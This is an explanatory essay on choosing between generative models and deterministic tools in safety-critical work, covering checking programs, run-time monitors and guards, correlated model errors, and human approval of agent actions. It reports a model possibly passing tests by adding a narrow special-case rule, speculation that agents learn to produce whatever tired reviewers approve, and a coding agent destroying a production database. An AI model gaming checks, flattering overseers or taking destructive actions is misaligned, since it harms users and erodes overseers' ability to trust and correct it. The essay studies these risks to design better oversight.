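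Her argument depends on how unpredictable models' errors are, as well as how often they occur. Engineers can plan around a fault if they know when it will occur. If a car's camera detected false obstacles only in tunnels, for example, the car could turn up its headlights there. But nobody can yet predict when a generative model will hallucinate, and war constantly produces situations unlike those in its training data. A human supervisor would not be a reliable safeguard, because weapons act too quickly and time pressure encourages automation bias.

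Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts, and she argues that generative AI struggles with mathematics, which is no longer true of the best models. But her point about unpredictable errors still applies to a model that makes one error in 420 answers, if nobody can predict which answer will be wrong.

Cummings also acknowledges the objection that developers discover some faults only by using a system in the real world, as happened when self-driving cars braked for obstacles that weren't there. She proposes building physical test ranges where a failure would not kill anyone. In a later paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) still calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons. But she recommends strict testing instead of an outright ban on all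 AI in weapons, since the same technology also runs household devices and plans aircraft routes. In *The AI Danger In the Making*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society also calls for rigorous testing before such technology goes into weapons.

Both of Cummings's papers chart AI systems by how non-deterministic they are and how likely they are to injure or kill someone if they fail. Generative AI in weapons falls in the corner where both are highest. The chart is a useful warning, but determinism is a poor substitute for measuring errors. A land mine, for example, is about as deterministic as a weapon can be, yet it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it.

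Cummings's broader claim, that generative AI has no place in any safety-critical system, is harder to defend. Medicine is safety-critical, and clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya made fewer errors when a language model checked their records. The clinicians still made the decisions and usually had time to think about the model's warnings.

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like deliveries and staffing, have a different objection. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model produces plausible text, whereas a plan has to be feasible, meaning that someone can carry it out. Suppose a hospital asks a language model to write a weekly roster for 40 nurses. The roster may look sensible and still put one nurse on two wards at the same time. The manager can tell the model not to do this, but "prompts are not enforceable constraints",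 as Dai and colleagues put it.

An optimisation program, by contrast, accepts only rosters that satisfy every rule, and it can report when none exists. But this guarantee covers only the rules somebody entered. If nobody recorded that a nurse is on leave, the program can assign her a shift she cannot work.

Dai and colleagues also argue that training teaches models to do well in typical cases, whereas most of the harm in operations comes from rare ones, such as several suppliers failing in the same week. They conclude that systems need more fixed structure as they become more autonomous. They suggest generators in which only the starting point is random and every later step follows a fixed equation, so an engineer can replay the steps that produced an output. They present this as a design idea and don't claim that it performs better.

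They do not oppose generative models in general. They cite a laboratory study in which a group of AI agents ran a simulated supply chain at lower cost than human teams. They also describe a version of the simulation in which people give instructions in ordinary language and an optimisation program makes the decisions. A hospital could build its roster the same way, with a language model turning the manager's email into rules for the program.

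### The case against fixed rules

A fixed rule covers only the situations its author thought of. The Boeing 737 MAX's software did not account for the failure of a single sensor, and the Lufthansa jet's rule for detecting a landing did not account for the way the jet touched down in Warsaw. Cummings herself gives the example of an American drone that a Russian jet dumped fuel on and then damaged in 2023. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and the signal delay kept its remote crew from reacting in time.

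Rules also handle ordinary language badly. A program that looks for patients with high cholesterol needs a list of every drug that treats it, every brand name and every common misspelling, and somebody has to keep that list up to date. A good language model can usually infer the meaning of an unfamiliar phrase from context, and it would probably also have distinguished hydrocortisone from cortisone.

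General-purpose models can also do many kinds of task. In Nusrat's test, the same models handled ten kinds of calculation, from radiation treatment to the thickness of a protective wall, without a separate program for each. A hospital may have no calculator for a task that comes up twice a year, and the realistic alternative to a language model may be a tired physicist using a spreadsheet.

A generative model's breadth is dangerous if it answers questions it cannot answer correctly. A calculator program can stop when a patient's weight is missing, whereas a language model may fill in a plausible one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

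The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions. If one guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%, the first will give about 12 wrong answers and the second about one. These rates come from questions that test a model's memory, so they may differ when the model is given a document containing the answer. Still, anyone choosing a model for work where a wrong answer is worse than no answer should compare guessing rates as well as accuracy.

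### Questions for choosing between them

| Question | Reason to use a deterministic tool | Reason to use a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone write down the rule? | Yes, as for adding up a bill | No, as for writing a kind letter |
| What do the inputs look like? | Numbers and choices in labelled fields | Free text, speech or photographs |
| How costly is a rare error? | Very costly, or hard to undo | Cheap, or easy for the user to notice |
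| Must an auditor be able to reproduce the result? | Yes, as for a tax bill | No, as for ideas for a slogan |
| How often do cases arise that no rule foresaw? | Rarely | Often |

The first question should usually be whether anyone can write down the rule for the decision. If nobody can, a deterministic tool is not an option, however serious an error would be. A person then has to decide, perhaps with a model's advice. If someone can write the rule down and the inputs are already in labelled fields, a generative model adds cost and risk without much benefit.

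There are also alternatives to fixed rules besides generative models. The software in the Swedish breast-screening trial learned from examples, but its main output is a simple risk score. It is much easier for researchers to measure how often such a score is right than to grade free text.

In many tasks, a deterministic tool is the better choice for some parts and a generative model for others. Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask for a refund. A language model is well suited to finding the order number and the reason in a rambling message, but a program should check whether the purchase was less than 30 days ago, because the rule is exact and the date is in the shop's records. If the customer writes that the parcel arrived late because of a flood, the rule may give an unfair result, so an employee should decide. The program should also set the amount of the refund, so that a persuasive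 email cannot increase it.

### A kidney calculation

Doctors often estimate how well a patient's kidneys work before choosing a dose, because weak kidneys remove many drugs slowly. The Cockcroft-Gault formula uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out. For a man, the formula is:

**clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)**

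For a woman, the result is multiplied by 0.85. Suppose a language model reads a man's notes and finds that he is 80 years old, weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL. A program then applies the formula:

- Correct weight: (140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) = 3,600 / 108 = about 33 mL/min
- Weight misread as 80 kg: (140 − 80) × 80 / (72 × 1.5) = 4,800 / 108 = about 44 mL/min

The model might make this mistake because the notes contain an old weight, or because it confuses his weight with his age. If the hospital halves the dose of a drug when clearance is below 40, the man will get twice as much as he should.

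The program calculated correctly both times. With the right formula, it will give 33 for the correct inputs every time, and anyone can confirm the result with a pocket calculator. But it cannot check whether the weight belongs to this patient or is up to date.

The program also cannot determine whether the formula suits the patient. The formula assumes that his creatinine level is steady, so it can overestimate his kidney function if his kidneys have just begun to fail. "Weight" can also mean several things. Zhong and colleagues describe an 87-year-old man who weighed 48 kg, below the ideal weight of 59.6 kg for his height. Their rule uses the actual weight when it is below the ideal, which gave a clearance of about 25. Using the ideal weight would have given about 31. A doctor or pharmacist has to choose the rule before a programmer can code it.

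The best time for a person to check the values is after the model has read them and before the program calculates with them. The mistake is hard to see in the result, because 44 is as believable as 33 for an 80-year-old man. An automatic range check would not catch it either, since 80 kg is a normal weight. The screen should therefore show each value and its date beside the sentence it came from, and the program should calculate only after someone confirms them. A nurse who has just helped the man out of bed may well notice that he does not weigh 80 kg. If the hospital already stores his latest weight in a labelled field, it is better for the program to take it from there and not use the model for that step.

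The formula also shows that errors in some values change the result more than errors in others. If the model misreads his age as 75, the result rises only from 33 to 36. If it misreads his creatinine as 1.0, the result rises to 50. Staff should therefore check the weight and creatinine level most carefully. Nobody has to repeat the arithmetic for each patient, provided that someone has tested the program and retests it whenever it changes.

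## How can a generative model's output be checked before it is used?

In the kidney calculation, a person checks the values that a language model has extracted before a program uses them. For other tasks, a program can check the finished result. Suppose a school uses a model to draw up an exam timetable for 900 pupils. Finding a timetable in which no pupil has two exams at once is hard, but checking one is easy. A short program goes through each pupil's exams, and if any two clash, it rejects the timetable and has the model generate another.

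In this arrangement the model only generates proposals, and a checking program accepts or rejects them. If the checking program is correct, it never accepts a proposal that contains a clash, so an unreliable model only wastes time. The school doesn't need to know how the model works or how often it fails.

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) used a language model to write code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The code had to compile, get through an automatic search for common programming faults and pass a set of tests before it could run in a driving simulator. After a failure, the model received feedback and generated a new version. Kirchner and Knoll advise against identifying the exact failed test in the feedback. If the feedback specified that the car had not braked for an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the model might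 add a rule for exactly 30 metres and pass without solving the problem.

In *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026), ten senior experts at four companies described similar loops. One said that a model "becomes much better" with access to a compiler, which reports code that breaks the rules of the programming language. The experts still wanted engineers to validate the code, since a program can compile and do the wrong thing.

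### Choosing an arrangement for each task

A program can check only some kinds of work, so *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) divides an engineering job into units and assigns each unit one of six arrangements.

| Arrangement | How the result comes about | What the arrangement guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checking | A program accepts the AI's output only if it meets the specification | Every accepted output meets the specification, if the checking program is correct |
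| Statistical acceptance | A program accepts outputs that score above a tested threshold | At a stated confidence, no more than a stated share of accepted outputs break the specification |
| Human judgement with AI advice | A person does the work and may consult AI | An authorised person made the decision |
| Human acceptance of an AI draft | A named person accepts, revises or rejects the draft | No draft goes out without that person's recorded acceptance |
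| Retained deterministic tool | An established tool does the work | No AI output replaces the tool's |
| No AI | Usually, people do the work | Nothing made by AI enters the result |

Tan does not rank the arrangements, because they guarantee different things. The two that rely on a person guarantee only who made the decision. That can fall far short of guaranteeing a correct decision, as doctors' record of accepting wrong advice shows.

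To choose an arrangement, engineers first split the job into units small enough for a single one to suit the whole unit. For each unit they write down the requirement, meaning what the result has to achieve. Where possible, they turn it into a specification that someone with authority approves. They then go through these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Does an established deterministic tool already do the work, and would AI add too little to justify using it? Keep the tool.
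2. Is AI unable to help, or not permitted to? Leave it out.
3. Does a person have to produce the result, for technical or organisational reasons? Let AI advise at most.
4. Is there an approved specification and a working program that checks outputs against it? Use deterministic checking.
5. Is there an approved specification and a statistical test that somebody has calibrated on cases of this kind? Use statistical acceptance.

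If every answer is "no", a named person accepts or rejects the AI's draft. Finally, the engineers record the evidence the arrangement depends on, such as tests of the checking program or proof that the reviewer has the authority to decide. If any of this evidence is missing, the existing process continues without AI.

The procedure is usefully strict because it counts only checking programs that already exist. Its weakness is that, by default, people get the drafts that nobody has found a way to check, much as Bainbridge's operators got the tasks that nobody had found a way to automate. The questions also require judgement, and Tan acknowledges that splitting the same job differently can lead to different arrangements.

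### A wing spar

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. Of the 17 units of work, six kept established tools, six went to a person with AI advice, four went to a person who accepted or rejected AI drafts, and one used deterministic checking. Statistical acceptance was not available because a one-off design has no series of similar cases for testing.

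In the unit with deterministic checking, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a design program that generates the spar's shape. The model had no access to the checking program or the reference design. The checking program ran the model's code, loaded the resulting shape and measured its outline, holes, stiffeners and overall size. Tan had already tested the checking program on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject, and every result was as expected. The model's first attempt passed all 23 checks. If three attempts had been rejected, an engineer would have written the design program instead, subject to the same checks.

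Conventional software then calculated the stresses by dividing the spar into a mesh of thousands of small pieces. A finer mesh should give a more accurate answer, so engineers refine the mesh until the answer settles, or converges. Tan had decided in advance that a stress result could pass only if it changed by no more than 5% between the medium and the fine mesh.

In the flange, one of the spar's load-bearing strips, the calculated stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, an increase equal to 25.9% of the final figure. Both values are well below the 469 megapascals the metal can take before it deforms permanently, but the stress was still rising, and these calculations could not show where it would stop. One other part of the spar had the same problem. The evaluation program therefore passed none of the stress criteria, and under Tan's rules an engineer had to judge them. The buckling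 result had settled, and it passed.

Tan later looked at only the middle of the flange, where the stress had changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests the problem was confined to the ends. The verdict still stood, because changing the rule after seeing the result would have made it easy to keep adjusting it until everything passed.

Tan does not claim that the spar is safe, that the work meets any regulation, that the whole workflow is dependable or that AI saved any time. Tan also made the human decisions in the study, so nobody independent reviewed them. One accepted design is almost no evidence of how often the model would succeed. Because the model got it right the first time, the run did not show whether the checking program would catch a real AI mistake rather than one an engineer planted.

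### When the specification leaves something out

If the specification for a school's exam timetable requires only that no pupil has two exams at once, a checking program can correctly pass a timetable that gives a pupil four exams in one day or puts the chemistry practical in a room without gas taps.

An accepted output can be wrong even when the checking program works perfectly, and Tan treats this as a separate problem from bugs in the program. Engineers can test a checking program thoroughly and sometimes prove that it matches its specification, but they usually cannot prove that the specification matches the requirement, because people state requirements in ordinary language and leave much unsaid.

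Tan's stress rule had a gap of this kind. It excluded the area at the end where a clamp holds the spar, to avoid a misleading peak in stress there. During the run, a second peak appeared at the other end, where the load enters. The rule did not exclude that area, so the result did not pass. In another case, a gap might let a bad design through.

Aviation's experience suggests that gaps in a system's requirements are the more dangerous kind of error. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on long careers in safety-critical software. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check a system against its specification. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover every hazard, citing the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor.

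A second person can reduce the risk by writing their own specification from the original requirement, without seeing the first version, and then comparing the two. It also helps to decide who will check whatever the program doesn't. If the school tells the deputy head to check only that the timetable is fair, because the program handles clashes, nobody checks that lessons needing gas taps are in rooms that have them. A reviewer with such a narrow instruction can be less useful than one who reads the whole timetable with no instructions.

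Tan also works out when a checked AI does better than the people who did the job before. If the checking program is correct, and people handle the rejected cases as well as they always did, then:

**gain = a × (h − g)**

The share of good results changes by a × (h − g), where a is the share of cases in which the program accepts the AI's output, h is the share of those cases that people would have got wrong, and g is the share of accepted outputs that meet the specification but not the requirement. Suppose the program accepts 80% of outputs and people would have got 5% of those cases wrong. If g is 2%, the share of good results rises by 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4 percentage points. If g is 7%, it falls by 1.6 points, even though the checking program makes no errors in either case.

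Both h and g are hard to measure. A program may accept mostly easy cases, which people would rarely have got wrong, so using people's overall error rate for comparison would make the AI look better than it is. g includes mistakes that nobody thought to look for. A school could estimate it by recording every complaint about a timetable that had passed the check.

### Guards and backups

A program can check a timetable before anyone uses it, but software that flies an aircraft issues commands continuously. Those commands have to be checked while the system runs, and a backup has to take over when a check fails.

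Testing software in advance is not enough when a failure would be catastrophic. An airliner should suffer such a failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Engineers avoid this problem with ordinary aircraft software by also examining its design, but nobody understands the inner workings of a neural network well enough to do the same.

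Another component can make up for a weak one. This may be a guard, a program that checks the system's behaviour against fixed limits and is simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. It may also be a second system, built differently from the main one, that can take over from it or produce results for engineers to compare. The position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends treating the AI parts of any system as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside.

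A guard can be simple because it doesn't have to do the main system's job. A reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow, to detect that the core is leaving its safe range. An AI can fly an unmanned aircraft freely inside a permitted block of airspace, with ordinary navigation and guidance systems to detect when the aircraft is about to leave and steer it back. An industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses guards of this kind.

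*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an introduction to the subject, describes a common design that adds three parts to the main controller. A monitor checks for approaching danger, a backup controller can bring the aircraft to safety, and a switch transfers control from the main controller to the backup. The monitor has to trigger the switch while the backup can still succeed. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and its backup needs five seconds to turn it round, the switch has to happen at least 100 metres from the boundary, or farther away if the drone's position is uncertain.

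*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system as an example of this structure. The automatic pull-up is the backup, and the human pilot is the controller that nobody can verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning, but calls this kind of guard the most likely near-term route to certifying neural networks that control aircraft. The best-known example therefore shows that a guard can rescue a pilot, and the case for using one with AI depends mainly on the similarity of the two problems.

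A guard's reliability is limited by the information it has. An aircraft can check its position against the coordinates of an airspace boundary without any AI. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians, and finding them usually takes AI. If the guard relies on the car's own detection system, it will miss any pedestrian that system misses. A guard with its own radar and no AI avoids this problem, but it can do little except brake hard, and it may do so for a harmless object such as a cardboard box.

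Nuclear plants reduce this trade-off with an extra layer. A limiting system moves the reactor back towards normal before the shutdown system has to act, so that shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, stay rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same for cars. An AI system used only for safety could change lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, so that the simple emergency brake would be needed less often. Sometimes it is easier to change the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

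### How many clean trials are enough?

For some tasks, people can judge whether an output meets the specification, but having them judge every output would cost too much. Tan gives the hypothetical example of a model that summarises inspection records for thousands of similar parts. Engineers could review a sample of the summaries and use the results to decide which of the rest to accept without review.

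Suppose they review n summaries, chosen at random from those the system would accept, and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 trials without an error, the engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, though they have not shown that it is zero.

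| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A single error among the trials raises the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. Even 30,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Only summaries that the system would accept count towards the total, so if it accepts 60% and sends the rest to people, the engineers need about 50,000 summaries to get 30,000 that count.

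The result holds only if the trials are independent, the reviewers are right, and the model and the kind of records stay the same. A company that switches to a new model has to repeat the trials, even if the new model is better on average. It also has to set the threshold for acceptance before the trials, because a threshold chosen to fit the results will look better than it is.

Tan adds that engineers also have to show that the system accepts a useful share of outputs, because a system that rejects everything would never accept a wrong output.

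Even a sound estimate of the error rate is an average. An error rate of 1% might mean that every summary has a 1% chance of being wrong, or that the system is wrong about half the time on the 2% of records that describe a rare kind of crack. Engineers who care about such cracks need a separate sample of records that describe them, and may never have enough.

### When several models agree

Accepting the answer that several models agree on takes much less work than reviewing 30,000 cases, but it is a weaker check when the models fail on the same cases, as they often do. If three models each made an error in 1% of cases, and their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong together in about 0.03% of cases. The rate would be higher if they tended to fail on the same cases.

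*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tests whether programs written separately by AI coding agents fail independently. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The agents used different models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on the same million test inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

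The team then tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority's answer. On average, a single program failed on about 387 inputs and a group of three on 131, a reduction of about 66%. About two thirds of the groups made no errors at all. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in the million, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

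Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. When three programs agree on such a part, their agreement may only mean that the models that wrote them misread the same sentence in the same way. The 1986 experiment found that people do this too.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an older formula to show why this happens when one model writes code and another checks it:

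**chance that an error gets through = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance**

The covariance between the first model's error rate and the second model's miss rate measures how much the two models have trouble with the same tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The first model makes no errors on easy tasks and errs on 20% of hard ones. The second misses no errors on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. Both rates average 10%, and multiplying the averages gives an undetected error in 1% of tasks. But all the errors are in the hard half, where 20% × 20% = 4% of tasks have an undetected error. That is 2% of all tasks, and the covariance is the difference of 1 percentage point.

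As models improve, they may become less useful for checking each other's output because they make more of the same mistakes. Tan cites two 2025 studies. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem cites Nogueira and colleagues, who combined five programs by majority vote and got less than half the improvement they would have got if the programs' errors had been independent.

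*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that an engineer at a telecommunications company said one AI system should write the code and another should write the checks on it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't test their own work. That is a sensible minimum, but using models from two companies doesn't guarantee independence, because both may have been trained on much the same public text.

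Ghanem proposes measuring how independent the checking model is of the first model instead of assuming it. A company can compare how often the checking model misses the first model's own errors with how often it misses errors planted by someone else. If it misses 30% of the first model's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the two models share blind spots, and the company should look for a different checker. A deterministic tool is often a better checker because it doesn't learn from the same text as the first model, but it finds only the kinds of fault it was designed to find.

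Agreement between models can count toward a confidence score if someone has tested how well the score predicts correct answers. Disagreement is useful even without such a test. If three models each give a different answer, at least two are wrong, and a person should look at the case.

### What people still have to decide

Ghanem leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the system should do, answering for the result, and keeping the authority to stop the system. An automatic monitor can trigger the stop, but a person has to choose the monitor and set its limits. None of this requires a person to approve each output. It is harder to say whether such approval adds anything when an AI agent is about to act.

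In Tan's case study, the engineer also had to judge cases that the rules left open. The engineer had a specific question to answer, whether a stress that had not settled was acceptable, much as the German screening alerts showed radiologists a specific area to look at again.

Deciding what the system should do probably deserves the most time, because a mistake in the specification affects every output that passes the check, rather than a single case. At the school, someone has to decide whether four exams in a day are acceptable, and for which pupils, before the program can check for it.

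## Can people oversee AI agents by approving their actions?

Before an AI agent runs a command, changes a file or sends data to another computer, it often has to show the proposed action with buttons to allow or refuse it. In principle, the person who answers has complete control over what the agent does.

### What a request leaves out

An agent might ask a user to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The command runs a program whose contents the request doesn't show, so it could install a harmless library or delete a folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information (some reports involved both).

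To judge a request, a person has to know what the command will do, whether it fits the task, which systems it will reach and whether anyone can undo it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain this information. Suppose an agent gets permission to copy a customer list into a folder and, an hour later, to publish the folder. Both requests look reasonable, and only someone who remembers the first will realise that the second puts the customers' addresses online.

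Someone who approves an AI agent's actions judges one step of a long task, often without having followed the earlier steps, and the step takes effect as soon as they approve it. By contrast, a radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a mammogram compares one image with one answer, and nothing happens to the patient until somebody acts on the result.

Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and 1 in 500 is harmful. In a five-day week the reviewer sees 1,000 requests, about two of them harmful. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful ones lets about one through every week, or about 50 a year. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take 100 minutes a day, almost all of it on harmless actions.

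*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a tired reviewer more requests can make the outcome worse. In the same example, suppose a filter passes on only the 20 riskiest requests each day, and these include 90% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer reads more carefully and catches 80% of those, the reviewer stops 72% of harmful actions instead of 50%, even though nobody looks at the other 180 requests. The gain depends on people becoming more careful when they have less to review.

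### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They could still be reviewing carefully, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if 1 in 500 were harmful. The share of harmful requests that people refuse is a more useful measure.

Anthropic studied this by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue, but even the fresh reviewers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands.

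Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with its own automated reviewer. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers working on their own projects would probably do better. Some of the decline might also come from differences between testers, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

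Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop").

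That is plausible, but people who no longer make the agent wait for approval also have more reason to interrupt it. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruptions therefore show that people pay some attention, but not that they catch dangerous actions.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see any later checks by its customers.

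### Programmers who supervise agents

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These habits are self-reported, so the real ones may be worse.

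For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started work, by setting limits, writing instructions and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they often treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

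*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) is more reassuring. It draws on 13 field observations and 99 survey responses, and concludes that experienced developers plan carefully, supervise actively and give agents only a few tasks at a time. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can plan carefully and still skim the finished code. But both describe the agents of 2025, and developers now give agents longer tasks.

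In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that people missed when supervising a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

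In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them from a customer's bill. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the error, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of an error on their own screens but did not recognise it.

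An obvious failure made people more careful, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came immediately after an obvious failure. When a task without errors came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but those 11 cases came from only six people.

The tasks were small and the researchers had planted the errors, so the exact rates won't carry over to real projects. A programmer who knows a project well has an advantage these participants lacked, but may have to review thousands of lines instead of one function.

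### A deleted database

In early 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. He managed his systems with Terraform, a program that can create or destroy an entire setup of servers, networks and databases with one command. He put the new site in the same setup as his existing site, DataTalks.Club, to avoid the trouble and cost of keeping two setups. Claude had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware.

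Because of a small mistake in configuring a new laptop, the automation then could not distinguish real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete (Fortune, 2026). The agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course records.

Terraform has its own approval step, in which a "plan" command lists the intended changes before an "apply" command makes them. A commenter on dsr12's forum post *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) quoted Grigorev admitting that he had let the agent run both commands "instead of going through the plan manually". Grigorev, who did not blame Claude, said in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had seen the agent run the command to destroy the setup and had not stopped it.

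The deletion also removed the recovery snapshots he could see. Amazon still had a backup but took 24 hours to make it available to him.

Grigorev had the authority and the technical skill to stop the agent, and the command was on his screen. He probably did not realise in time how much the command would destroy. Keeping the two sites in separate setups would have limited what one command could affect, whether or not he was paying attention.

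### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Grigorev made his mistake in a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents also has a lasting effect on the people who do it: "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for this comes from several kinds of system.

| Step in the argument | Where the evidence comes from |
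|---|---|
| Requests and logs arrive faster than people can judge them, so people stop reading closely | Agents: companies' reports and users' own accounts |
| Reviewers rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the plan | Agents: the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| People who seldom need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing | Older automation, including Bainbridge's work |
| People who stop doing a task lose the ability to judge it | Older automation, and AI that answers questions or drafts text |
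| Companies train agents on people's approvals, so agents learn to produce whatever tired people approve | No direct evidence: an inference from chatbots that flatter their users |

The evidence for the top two rows is good, although Passi co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not fully independent support. But these rows describe attention and habits, which might recover after a rest. The claim that supervision damages people's abilities depends on the next two rows, whose evidence comes from other kinds of work.

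Bainbridge's argument may well apply to agents, since a programmer who no longer writes code loses practice much as the operators she described did. But Dissanayake and colleagues found no relationship between people's experience with agents and the share of hidden errors they fixed. Skill in the programming language did matter, with beginners fixing 17% of the errors and advanced programmers 57%. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience in either direction. A better test would randomly assign programmers to supervise agents or write code themselves for six months, then have everyone search for the same planted errors.

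Mitchell and colleagues discuss three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work proceeds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. Nobody has shown whether their new method catches more mistakes.

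Mitchell and colleagues reject the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person still has to read them and that an explanation can create unjustified trust. In the radiology experiments, step-by-step reasoning did not make doctors better at rejecting wrong diagnoses, which supports their argument. A better display also cannot prevent fatigue from an overlong shift.

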